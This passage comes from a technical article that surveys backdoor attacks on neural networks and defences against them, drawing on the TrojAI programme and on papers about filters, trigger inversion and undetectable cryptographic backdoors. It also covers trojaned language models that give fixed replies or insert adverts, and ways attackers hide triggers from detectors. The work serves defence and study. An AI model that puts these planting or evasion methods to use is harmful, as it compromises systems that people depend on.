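A backdoor attacker instead adds a flat sticker of 20 × 20 pixels, 150 levels brighter than the background. In the middle of the sticker, all nine pixels in the blur's window are the same, so the blur has no effect. Along a straight edge, six of the nine belong to the sticker, so the edge pixels don't change either. The background has a majority only at the corners, so the blur changes only four pixels in the picture.

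| | Pixels the blur changes | Average change | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain picture | 0 | 0 | Passes it |
| With FGSM-style noise | About 18,000 | 5.8 | Rejects it |
| With the sticker | 4 | 0.01 | Passes it |

The model then receives the sticker and outputs "speed limit". Real photographs have texture, so their averages start above zero, but a flat sticker covers some of that texture and can lower the average. Using the blur as a purifier wouldn't help much either, since it would remove only the sticker's corners.

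Feature squeezing fails because a backdoored model can give the same wrong answer before and after squeezing, which leaves no disagreement to detect. If the model gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.99 before squeezing and 0.97 afterwards, with the remaining probability on "stop", the score is 0.04, far below the ImageNet threshold of 1.21.

Randomised smoothing has the same problem, although its proof still holds. If the sticker changes each of its 1,200 colour values by half the full range, its L2 size is about 17, while the largest radius in Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results was 3. Smoothing may also certify the wrong label, because the sticker can still be visible in the noisy copies.

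Filters that learn what clean images look like have a better chance of catching a backdoor trigger, since a strange object may not match what they learned. But a sticker that covers less than 1% of the picture adds little to the average reconstruction error. An attacker can also choose a trigger that already appears in clean images, or blur and compress some of the poisoned training pictures so that the model learns to recognise the trigger after processing.

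### No samples of the trigger

A defender can generate adversarial examples by running FGSM or PGD on their own model. No equivalent method produces a backdoor's trigger, because the attacker chose it and kept it secret. Without images that contain the trigger, the defender can't run the genetic search, train a detector on attacks or measure recall.

If defenders guess that the trigger is a yellow square and fit a filter to examples of it, the real trigger could still be a red triangle or a sepia tint, which may have nothing in common with those examples. The remaining source of information is the model, since the rule linking the trigger to the backdoor behaviour must be somewhere in its weights.

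### The TrojAI programme

IARPA's TrojAI programme spent several years looking for backdoors, which it calls trojans, in finished models. According to the final report by Reese and colleagues, IARPA announced the programme in 2019 and began work in 2020. In 2022, it extended the programme to more types of model and to mitigation, which means removing or weakening trojans.

The programme inspected models because many organisations buy, download or adapt models that others have trained. These organisations rarely have access to the original training data, so they can't search it for poisoned examples, but they can examine the model before they use it. Inspection can take place before the trigger ever appears, whereas a filter first receives the trigger during a real attack.

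The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other testers built 19,264 models, ranging from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. About half of the models had trojans. Research teams submitted detectors, which are programs that take a model and return the probability that it has a trojan. NIST ran the detectors on hidden models so that nobody could find a trigger by studying the inputs and outputs by hand.

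NIST first used a score that heavily penalised confident mistakes. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid the penalty, so NIST switched to AUC. AUC depends only on how well a detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Adversarial examples made the tests harder to interpret. If a detector finds a patch that makes a model misread a sign, the patch could be a planted trigger or an adversarial example that would also work on a clean model. The testers therefore tried to make every model accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples, so that trojans would be easier to identify.

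### Triggers in the tests

| Model | Triggers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers | A coloured polygon on the sign or in the background, or a photo effect over the whole image | A wrong label chosen by the attacker |
| Object detectors | A plain or textured polygon | An object disappears, moves or gets the wrong label, or a false one appears |
| Language models | A word or short phrase | A wrong label, a fixed reply, or an advert added to a correct answer |
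| Navigation agents | Rescaled sensor values, a cross-shaped pattern of hazards, certain wall colours, or objects that follow the agent | The agent goes to the wrong place or heads for a hazard |
| Malware and network classifiers | Particular feature values or bytes | A wrong label, such as "harmless" for malware |

Some image triggers affected every class, and others affected only one. Some polygon triggers worked only in a particular position or colour. A single model could contain up to four triggers.

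To make a trigger affect only stop signs, for example, the testers also put the polygon on other signs and kept their correct labels. The model then learned not to change the label because of the polygon alone. A defender who tried the same polygon on a sign other than a stop sign would see nothing unusual.

The photo effects are especially hard for input filters to handle because the trigger is itself an image filter. Reese and colleagues call these "instagram-triggers" and give a sepia tone as an example. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) points out that the change depends on the underlying image, whereas a polygon adds the same pattern to every picture. A sepia tone can change every pixel by far more than 8/255 without adding any speckle for a noise filter to measure.

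Converting the image to greyscale would remove the tint, but Gupta and colleagues' detectors use the greyscale version only to measure the image, and the model still receives the original. A purifier that shifts colours could even accidentally activate a colour-based trojan.

### Looking for trojans in the weights

Weight analysis searches a model's weights for traces of the planted rule, without running the model on any inputs. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* found one such trace in the final layer, where each label has its own row of weights. If a trigger makes the model give the same label to any picture, a much wider range of signals has to lead to that label than to the others. Training tends to achieve this by increasing the weights in that label's row.

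A simple outlier test can then pick out the label. Suppose the rows for five labels add up to 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.4. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the full range, which gives 1.2 / 1.5, or 0.8. With five values, anything above about 0.71 would be unusual. The test works best for triggers that affect every class, because a trigger that affects only stop signs requires a smaller adjustment.

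Most of the programme's weight-analysis detectors instead used classifiers trained on models known to be clean or trojaned, with statistics such as each layer's averages, extremes and singular values as inputs. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) used the weights themselves, without any information about the trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, this method tests how well each weight separates clean models from trojaned ones, keeps the 1,000 most useful weights, and fits a logistic regression to them.

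Comparing weights one by one relies on each weight having the same role in every model. This is often not the case when models start from different random weights, because two networks can have the same neurons in a different order and behave identically. Sorting the weights by size within each layer makes the order irrelevant. On one set of digit classifiers, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards the weights' positions, which hurts when the models all come from the same original network and their neurons are already in the same order. On one such set, sorting reduced the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

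These detectors don't need samples of the trigger, but they do need trojaned models, which someone has to train in advance. Like filters fitted to attack samples, they may therefore miss unfamiliar attacks. In one test on small clothing-image classifiers, the AUC reached 0.99 even when the triggers in the training and test models differed. But the test used only two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark, and a real attacker could use a very different method.

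Larger models are also harder to check by weight analysis, since many tiny changes can add up to a strong trojan without any of them standing out. A high score from a weight-analysis detector doesn't reveal the trigger, so the buyer can't demonstrate the problem to the seller.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to recover the trigger by searching for a change that gives the same wrong label on many clean images. A common version looks for a mask m, which marks where the trigger goes, and a pattern p to put there:

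minimise the average of J(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), t) over many images x, plus λ · (size of m)

Here f is the model, t is a suspected target label, J is the loss for that label, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The search must find a single change that works on all the images, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack finds a separate change for each one.

Neural Cleanse, an early detector of this kind, repeats the search for every label and compares the results. If nine labels each need a patch of 60 to 90 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth is probably a trojan's target. The defender would then have an approximate copy of the trigger and could use it to make the attack samples that were missing before.

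The search can be slow. If a trigger turns only one class into one other class, a model with 20 classes has 380 pairs to check. Object detectors take even longer to search because different objects and positions must also be covered. In one round, teams had ten minutes per model, but existing methods took about 50 hours. A team led by Purdue University reduced this to a few hundred seconds by starting with all the detector's boxes at once, then focusing on those that responded most.

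The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in five rounds:

| Round | Weight statistics | Linear weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | Not given | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs, September 2022 | Not given | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | Not given |
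| Language models, April 2024 | Not given | Not given | 1.00 |

Linear weight analysis did very well on traffic signs but performed close to chance on the second, more varied set of object detectors. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. They also found that backdoor detectors built for one type of data often failed on another and took a lot of work to adapt.

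The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 test models, and their trojans were unusually easy to find. Each trojan had a fixed trigger and a fixed reply. Given the word "mercury", one model completed the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" because its training had repeated those words so often.

The winning detector, BAIT, took advantage of this by searching for the reply instead of the trigger. It tries each possible first word (or part of a word) after a set of harmless prompts and checks whether the model then continues with near certainty. In a wider test that also included models the team had trained, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

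A later round used trojans that made the model answer the question correctly and then add an advert, often tailored to the question. A method like BAIT should work less well here because there is no fixed text to find. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem, despite the perfect score, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an idea or the context of a conversation.

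Trigger inversion also usually assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, an assumption that fails for a sepia tone. Some newer versions search the model's internal signals instead of the pixels, and one of these reached 93% detection accuracy in its own tests, which included triggers that change an image's style. Attackers can respond with a method called GRASP, which trains the trojan so that gradient-based searches have trouble finding it, much as gradient masking hides adversarial examples.

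About half the models in the tests had trojans, but the share outside the tests is probably far lower. The programme ran its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. If trojans are rare, most alarms could be false even when a detector has a high AUC, as is also the case for filters when adversarial images are rare.

### Triggers that nobody planted

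Some false alarms may come from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A model can learn a misleading shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit this without touching the data. In another of their examples, a model learns that playing fields usually mean a school, so the owners of a military base could disguise the base as a school in aerial photographs by building a football pitch.

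The programme's testers looked at clean models that at least half the teams had wrongly called trojaned. These made up 1% to 14% of the clean models, depending on the round. In some rounds, these models had received stronger adversarial training than the other clean models, but no explanation held in every round.

The testers then tried to create triggers for traffic-sign models by optimising patches, which is close to what trigger inversion does. The most relevant patches covered 5–15% of the sign, like the planted polygons. On trojaned models, the testers sometimes rediscovered the real trigger. With those cases excluded, clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable, and none of these small patches succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

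The report's summary warns that natural trojans make it hard to tell a flawed model from an attacked one. The patch tests suggest the two are easier to distinguish, at least for traffic signs, and the testers concluded that natural trojans did not seem to have distorted the programme's scores. But the tested models had some protection against adversarial examples. In an earlier round without adversarial training, Purdue's team found that natural triggers were common and caused many false alarms.

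Ex-Ray takes the internal signals that a suspected trigger changes and compares them with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If they largely match, the trigger is probably natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing detectors by 2% to 41%. But a natural trigger can still be dangerous, since a patch that works 70% of the time is good enough for many attackers.

### Backdoors that no test can find

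Better detectors will not solve the whole problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to find, given standard assumptions in cryptography. One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce:

1. The attacker creates a secret key and a matching public key.
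2. They build a check into the model that uses the public key to look for a valid signature in the fine details of each input.
3. If there is no valid signature, the model behaves normally.
4. If there is one, the model gives the label that the attacker wants.

The attacker can sign any input by changing it slightly. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the backdoor, so no feasible amount of testing with inputs will reveal it.

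Someone who inspects the network might still notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore hid a backdoor in the random numbers used by certain simple models that rely on random features. Even a person with all the weights and the training data can't feasibly tell the backdoored model from a clean one. The proof rules out a detector that works on every model. It doesn't contradict TrojAI's results, because it doesn't cover the deep networks in that programme.

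These backdoors use small changes to the input, so processing the input can help against them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's outputs over random nearby inputs can neutralise them, if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input and the defender knows a limit on the trigger's size. A yellow sticker used as a trigger would far exceed any such limit.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that a defender who has the training data cannot, in general, find the poisoned examples without making assumptions about the data, because a trigger is just another feature that predicts a label. Suppose a dataset contains 50 signs with yellow squares, all labelled "speed limit". An attacker may have added these examples, or some town may put yellow squares on its speed limit signs. The training data would be the same in both cases.

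Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that the examples containing it have the most influence on predictions for other examples that contain it. This lets them identify the poisoned examples. The TrojAI detectors also depend on assumptions, such as that the trigger is small or that the model resembles known trojaned models. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

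### Triggers hidden by image scaling

Preprocessing can also help the attacker. Most image models accept only one size of picture, so software shrinks each photograph first. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block and ignores the rest. If it keeps every fourth pixel in a row, an attacker can control the small picture by changing only those pixels:

| | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original row | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 |
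| After shrinking | 90, 90, 90 |
| Altered row | 240, 90, 90, 90, 240, 90, 90, 90, 240, 90, 90, 90 |
| After shrinking | 240, 240, 240 |

Shrinking an image by a factor of four in each dimension uses only one pixel in 16, and shrinking it by a factor of eight uses one in 64. Scattered specks in the full-size picture become a solid bright patch in the version the model receives.

In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) used image scaling to hide triggers in training images. A person who checks the full-size images is unlikely to notice the trigger, but it is clearly visible in the scaled-down versions the model learns from. The backdoors worked as well as ones with visible triggers, and existing detectors of scaling attacks did not reliably expose them.

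The position of a filter therefore matters. A median blur applied before shrinking would remove the isolated specks in this example, but applied afterwards it would leave nearly all of the solid patch they form. Shrinking the picture by averaging every pixel in each block would also make the trigger much fainter. None of these steps would affect a physical sticker on a real sign.

### The claim that dual filtering stops trojans

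Dasgupta and Gupta say in their 2022 paper on dual filtering that negative filtering, which uses outlier detectors to check each input after the model has labelled it, will prevent trojans from changing the model's decisions. Their experiments provide no evidence about trojans, because the attacks they test, including FGSM, BIM, PGD, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner, all alter inputs to a model that nobody has tampered with.

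If a backdoored model labels a stop sign "speed limit", the outlier detector for speed limit signs examines the image. That detector was trained on clean speed limit signs, so it might well flag a red octagon, whatever the trigger looks like. This is an advantage over a filter that measures noise.

However, the outlier detectors need trustworthy examples. If they learn from the same poisoned data as the model, their examples of normal speed limit signs already include stop signs with yellow squares. Clean data would avoid this, but a buyer who downloads a model may not have the original training images. The detectors would also have to recognise unusual photographs, not just unusual digits, and an attacker could choose two classes that look alike, such as speed limits of 30 and 80. To test the claim, Dasgupta and Gupta would need to run their system on models with planted triggers, with the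 outlier detectors trained on clean data in some tests and poisoned data in others.

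## Filters aimed at backdoor triggers

Other researchers have designed filters for triggers and tested them on models with planted backdoors. Some of these filters stop more than 95% of attacks. Each one relies on a feature that its designers expect triggers to share, such as sharp edges or a fixed position.

### Blurring the trigger

In TrojAI's mitigation rounds, teams tried to stop trojans from working instead of just finding them. Reese and colleagues report that a Boston University team blurred each image before the model received it. The team also tried a Fourier transform, which splits an image into patterns of different frequencies. The team removed the high frequencies, which carry fine detail and sharp edges, and rebuilt the image from the rest. Both filters rely on the observation that triggers are high-frequency patterns. Reese and colleagues give no results for either filter.

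A blur removes more of a small trigger than of a large one. Suppose a blur sets each pixel to half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's value in the same row. A bright vertical line one pixel wide keeps only half its extra brightness. An evenly bright sticker 20 pixels wide keeps all of its extra brightness except in the two edge pixels of each row, which keep three-quarters.

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence for the idea behind these filters. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so low frequencies dominate. Pasting in a patch adds sharp edges, and blending two unrelated pictures also makes neighbouring pixels differ more. Zeng and colleagues examined eight triggers and found strong high frequencies in all of them.

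One detector was trained on the frequencies of clean images and of copies altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or other pictures. The alterations were guesses at what an attack might look like, and none of the copies contained the triggers used in the test. The detector caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. On CIFAR-10, it caught 90.5% of images with a standard white-square trigger, while a version trained on raw pixels caught 1.4%.

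Half the test images were clean, so the false-positive rate can be calculated from the accuracy and the detection rate. It was about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 flagged about 63% of clean traffic signs. Further training on 100 clean signs and altered copies of them reduced this to about 17%.

Zeng and colleagues also designed a trigger without high frequencies. They used a clean model's gradient to find changes that pushed images towards a target label, smoothed each change and added it to the trigger. When they poisoned 10% of the training data with this trigger, it worked 97% of the time. The model's accuracy on clean images was 84.5%, compared with 85.5% for a model without a backdoor. Blurring ordinary patches gave triggers that worked only 76% of the time.

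After training on samples of the smooth trigger, the detector reduced the attack success rate to about 20%. But when the researchers trained it on a different blurred pattern, it failed to detect the smooth trigger. The Boston team's filters would probably fail too, because a blur keeps the low frequencies that make up this trigger.

### Scoring defences in the TrojAI rounds

A defence can stop every trigger by ruining the model, so the TrojAI programme scored defences on both security and accuracy. Its fidelity score is

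fidelity = (A − A′) / A × C′ / C

Here A and A′ are the attack success rates before and after the defence, and C and C′ are the accuracies on clean inputs. Suppose a filter reduces attack success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%. The filter removes 80% of the attack's success and keeps 90% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The programme sets the first factor to 1 for clean models. A defence that does nothing therefore scores 1 on clean models and 0 on trojaned ones, which averages 0.5 if half the models are clean.

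These are results from the image round in June 2024:

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy of trojaned models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the model's internal signals | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The last score is probably a misprint, because Reese and colleagues give 0.94 in their text. If half the models were clean, and accuracy and attack success both started near 100%, the scores calculated from the other columns are 0.52, 0.79 and 0.94. Under the same assumptions, weight pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights, did barely better than doing nothing.

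The scores for language models were low too. The best submission scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time. Another team reduced attack success to 41%, but its fidelity was 0.30 and its models then scored 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on a test with four possible answers per question.

A team at SRI International built the rejection and correction methods in the table. They trained a small network to compare the model's internal signals for a new image with those for 300 clean reference images. One version decides whether to reject the image. The other replaces the signals with corrected ones, so that the model gives the right label even if the image contains a trigger. Neither version is strictly an input filter, because both need access to the model's internals.

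The network's output doesn't depend on the order of the neurons or of the reference images, which helps it work on models it wasn't trained on. Rejection accuracy was 81% with one reference image and 90% with 300. Unsuitable reference images weakened the correction method. In a separate test of that method, 18% of attacks succeeded with suitable images, 29% with images from a different domain, and 26% when five of the 300 images contained triggers.

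These methods need attack samples. The SRI team trained them on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, using up to 20 clean and 20 poisoned images per model. The triggers were all patches, so the good scores are weak evidence that the methods would work against a trigger such as a sepia tone. Reese and colleagues themselves question whether it is realistic to assume that defenders have poisoned examples.

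### Blending the input with other pictures

A detector doesn't need samples of the trigger if it looks for the trigger's effect on the model's output. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each input with 100 clean images, one at a time, and runs the model on each blend. A clean input should produce many different labels, because the other images interfere with it, while a strong trigger should produce the attacker's label nearly every time. STRIP measures this variation with entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain and 3.32 when ten labels are equally likely, and rejects inputs whose average entropy falls below a threshold set using clean images. On CIFAR-10, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.28 would flag about 1% of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, STRIP caught every triggered image on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and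 missed 1.85% of those with a small square trigger on MNIST.

STRIP depends on the trigger determining the model's prediction whatever the picture. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may evade it with a trigger that works only on certain classes, such as stop signs. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (Do, Harikumar and colleagues, 2022) tested STRIP against one attack that uses a different trigger for each image and another that slightly warps the image. It missed more than 90% of the triggered inputs from each attack, even with a false-positive rate of 10%. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that an attacker can also train the backdoor so that the model's predictions have similar entropy for triggered and clean inputs.

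### Teaching a filter to erase triggers

Do and colleagues built two filters that don't assume one trigger works on every image. A defender who receives a backdoored classifier trains a filter network F on clean, labelled images. The classifier stays unchanged and labels the filtered image F(x) instead of the input image x.

Their variational input filter is an autoencoder, like MagNet's, but it deliberately limits how much information passes through. F turns each image into a random code and rebuilds the image from it. Training minimises

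−log p(y | F(x)) + λ₁ · ‖F(x) − x‖ + λ₂ · K

The first term is small when the classifier gives the filtered image its correct label y. The second is small when the filtered image looks like the original. K measures how far the distribution of the code is from a standard bell curve. If every image produced exactly that curve, the code would contain no information about the image. Increasing λ₂ therefore forces F to keep what it needs for the label and the general appearance and to discard other details, ideally including the trigger.

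The adversarial input filter also learns from synthetic triggers. It pits F against a second network, the generator G:

1. G receives random numbers and a target label k, and produces a mask and a pattern, as in trigger inversion.
2. The defender pastes the pattern onto a clean image, giving x̃.
3. Training adjusts G so that the classifier gives the label k to both x̃ and F(x̃), while the mask stays small.
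4. Training adjusts F so that the classifier gives the correct label to both F(x) and F(x̃), and both look like x.
5. The two networks take turns, so G keeps producing triggers that the current filter misses.

The defender still can't see the real trigger, but G can search the classifier for patterns that have the same effect, which partly makes up for the lack of trigger samples. Trigger inversion, by contrast, needs to find something close to the real trigger. Do and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse and three other methods on the attack that uses a different trigger for each image, and none recovered the triggers. Both filters still stopped most of these attacks.

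The table shows the attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | No filter | Variational filter | Adversarial filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 100% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Blended noise | 100% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Blended pictures | 100% | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| A different trigger for each image | 99.4% | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| Warping | 99.6% | 4.0% | 1.2% |

The variational filter reduced accuracy on clean images by 6 to 8 percentage points, and the adversarial filter reduced it by 4 to 6. For the warping attack, the adversarial filter's fidelity on the trojaned model works out to about 0.94. A version of the filter without the information limit or the synthetic triggers let through 37% of attacks with blended pictures.

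Do and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 filter on 7,000 clean images. With only 350 images and the same amount of training, the variational filter still limited the success rate of attacks that use a different trigger for each image to 4.7%, but clean accuracy fell by 11 points. The adversarial filter let through 13% of these attacks.

Do and colleagues also turned the filters into detectors to avoid losing accuracy on clean images. The classifier labels each image before and after filtering, and the system rejects the image if the labels differ. This is like feature squeezing, but with a filter trained to erase triggers. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial version missed between 0.9% and 5.9% of attacks and rejected 8% to 9% of clean images. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, it rejected 17% to 21% of clean images, which would be too many for most uses.

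Rejecting images makes more sense than filtering them when the trigger is large. With patches 23 pixels across on pictures 32 pixels wide, the variational filter still kept attack success to 7%. But the model's accuracy on the filtered images was 78 points lower than on clean ones, because the filter couldn't restore what the patch had covered. The corresponding detector caught 93% of the patched images and wrongly flagged 14% of clean ones.

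None of the attackers in these tests had prepared a trigger to survive the filter. Tests of simpler filters show how much difference such preparation can make.

### Moving the trigger

Many backdoors work only if the trigger looks the same and is in the same place as in the training images. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 models, triggered by a 3 × 3 patch in the corner of the image. Moving the patch by two or three pixels reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%.

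A defender doesn't know where the trigger is, but can move everything in the picture. Li and colleagues tried flipping each image from left to right. They also tried shrinking it by four pixels and placing the smaller version at random on a black background of the original size. Neither method requires trigger samples, clean images or access to the model. These are the attack success rates for one of their models:

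| Trigger | No filter | Flip | Shrink and pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 100% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Symmetrical trigger | 95.6% | 95.7% | 3.7% |
| Corner patch, trained to survive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended pattern, trained to survive | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.7% |

Flipping reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and shrinking reduced it by three to four. Against attackers who haven't prepared for them, these filters give good protection for a small loss of accuracy. Flipping had no effect on the symmetrical trigger because its mirror image is identical.

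For the last two rows, Li and colleagues randomly flipped, shrank and padded the poisoned images during training, so the model learned to recognise the trigger in many positions and sizes. The attacker doesn't have to predict the filter's random choices, because training averages over them, much as EOT does for adversarial examples.

Some attackers need to train the trigger on transformed images anyway. A sticker on a real sign is seen from different distances and angles, so the trigger never looks exactly as it did in training. When Li and colleagues photographed printed images from near and far, the ordinary corner patch failed, and the one trained on transformed images worked every time. The filter is therefore weakest against triggers designed for the physical world.

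Attackers can prepare backdoor triggers for image compression. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes an attack by Xue and colleagues, who trained a model on poisoned images and compressed copies of them, and trained it to represent both versions similarly. The trigger worked more than 97% of the time.

A transformation can itself be the trigger. *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which the backdoor activates only when the image is rotated to a particular angle. A purifier that rotates images at random could activate it by accident.

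### Searching for transformations that work together

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DeepSweep*, searched a library of 71 transformations for a combination that would stop several kinds of backdoor. Like the genetic search for filter sequences, this needs attack samples. They used three attacks for the search and five for testing:

1. Apply each transformation to 200 clean and 200 triggered images for each of the three attacks.
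2. Discard any transformation that leaves clean accuracy at 70% or less.
3. Keep the six that reduce attack success the most.
4. Use all six to transform 10,000 clean images, and retrain the backdoored model on the results for a short time.
5. Try different combinations of the six on triggered images, and choose the one that works best with the retrained model.

The winning combination uses two versions of a median blur and a step that randomly rotates, scales and shifts the image. It reduced average success across all eight attacks from 95.4% to 5.3%, while accuracy fell from 90.7% to 83.1%. Li and colleagues' filters did much worse on these attacks than in the group's own tests, with average attack success at 42% with flipping and 50% with shrinking and padding.

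The retraining was essential. The table shows the results for an attack whose trigger is a nearly invisible perturbation:

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| All six transformations on the input, no retraining | 42.0% | 61.0% |
| Retraining only | 39.0% | 78.5% |
| Retraining, then the three chosen transformations | 18.0% | 81.0% |

Transforming the input images without retraining the model led to more mistakes on clean images and left the model vulnerable to the backdoor. Retraining trains the model to recognise the transformed images and also weakens the backdoor. But a defender who can't change the model can only transform the images.

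The five attacks kept for testing were also similar to those used in the search. For example, one attack from each group used a watermark as its trigger, although the images and the model were different. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may not stop new types of trigger. They exclude triggers that are objects belonging in the scene, such as a special pair of glasses or a car with racing stripes.

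Qiu and colleagues consider an adaptive attack on their defence possible but difficult, because its transformations are partly random. They suggest making the attack harder by choosing at random between several combinations of transformations. Li and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that randomness makes such an attack difficult, since random shrinking and padding didn't stop a trigger that had also been randomly shrunk and padded during training. But Qiu and colleagues' defence also retrains the model, which might weaken such a trigger, so only a test could show whether an adaptive attack would work.

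### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Reese and colleagues warn that most trojan defences rely on rules of thumb, which attackers can learn to get around, and they call for methods with guarantees. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, even when nobody could feasibly detect it.

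Their methods draw on random self-reducibility, which means working out the answer to one question from the answers to random ones. Suppose a model should multiply a digit by 3 and give the last digit of the result, but an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes it answer 0 when the input is 7. The correct answer is 1, because 3 × 7 is 21.

The defender can get the answer for 7 without asking the model about 7. They choose a random digit, such as 4, add it to 7 to get 11, and keep only the last digit, 1. They then ask the model about 1 and 4, get the answers 3 and 2, and subtract to get 1, which is the correct answer for 7. This works because the rule is linear, so the answer for a sum is the sum of the answers.

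Each question on its own is a random digit that the attacker cannot influence. Of the ten possible choices, only 0 and 7 make the defender ask about 7 and get a wrong result. The defender can repeat the process with different random digits and take the most common answer.

This is a kind of input filter, because it needs only the model's answers and not its code, its weights or samples of the trigger. However, the guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues requires that the correct labels have suitable mathematical properties. In the example, the defender must know that the correct answers follow a linear rule. Nobody knows a comparable rule for stop signs. Adding a random picture to a photograph of a sign, as STRIP does, gives an image whose correct label is unclear, and there is no way to subtract the random picture's label afterwards.

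### Filtering as one layer

Reese and colleagues conclude that no single safeguard is enough. They advise organisations to combine run-time filtering with careful sourcing of data, checks on where a model came from, ordinary cybersecurity and monitoring of the model in use. They also note that even after correcting a trojan, a defender can't be sure that the model is completely clean, which is a reason to keep a filter in front of a repaired model.

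They also suggest using a lightweight detector to reject suspicious inputs as they arrive, and a slower process to correct the model later using those inputs. Like dual filtering, this gives the defender a chance to collect real triggers if the detector recognises some of them.

Some correction methods don't need those samples. SEAM, which came out of the TrojAI programme, retrains a model on clean images with random labels until it forgets both the trojan and its ordinary task. It then restores the ordinary task by training the model on a small set of correctly labelled images.

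Layers of defence, like sets of filters, help most when they miss different attacks. Large patches are a case that favours layering. Do and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse tends to pass models with large triggers as clean, because it looks for a label that needs an unusually small patch. Their variational filter, used as a detector, caught at least 93% of the large patches.

The smooth trigger of Zeng and colleagues has none of the high frequencies that their image detector originally looked for, and it also defeated a leading method for inspecting models. That method's AUC was 0.08, so it nearly always ranked clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones. The AUC rose to 0.69 after Zeng and colleagues added smooth triggers to the method's training. To find such shared weaknesses, a defender can plant backdoors with several kinds of trigger in test models and record which triggers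 get past every layer of defence.
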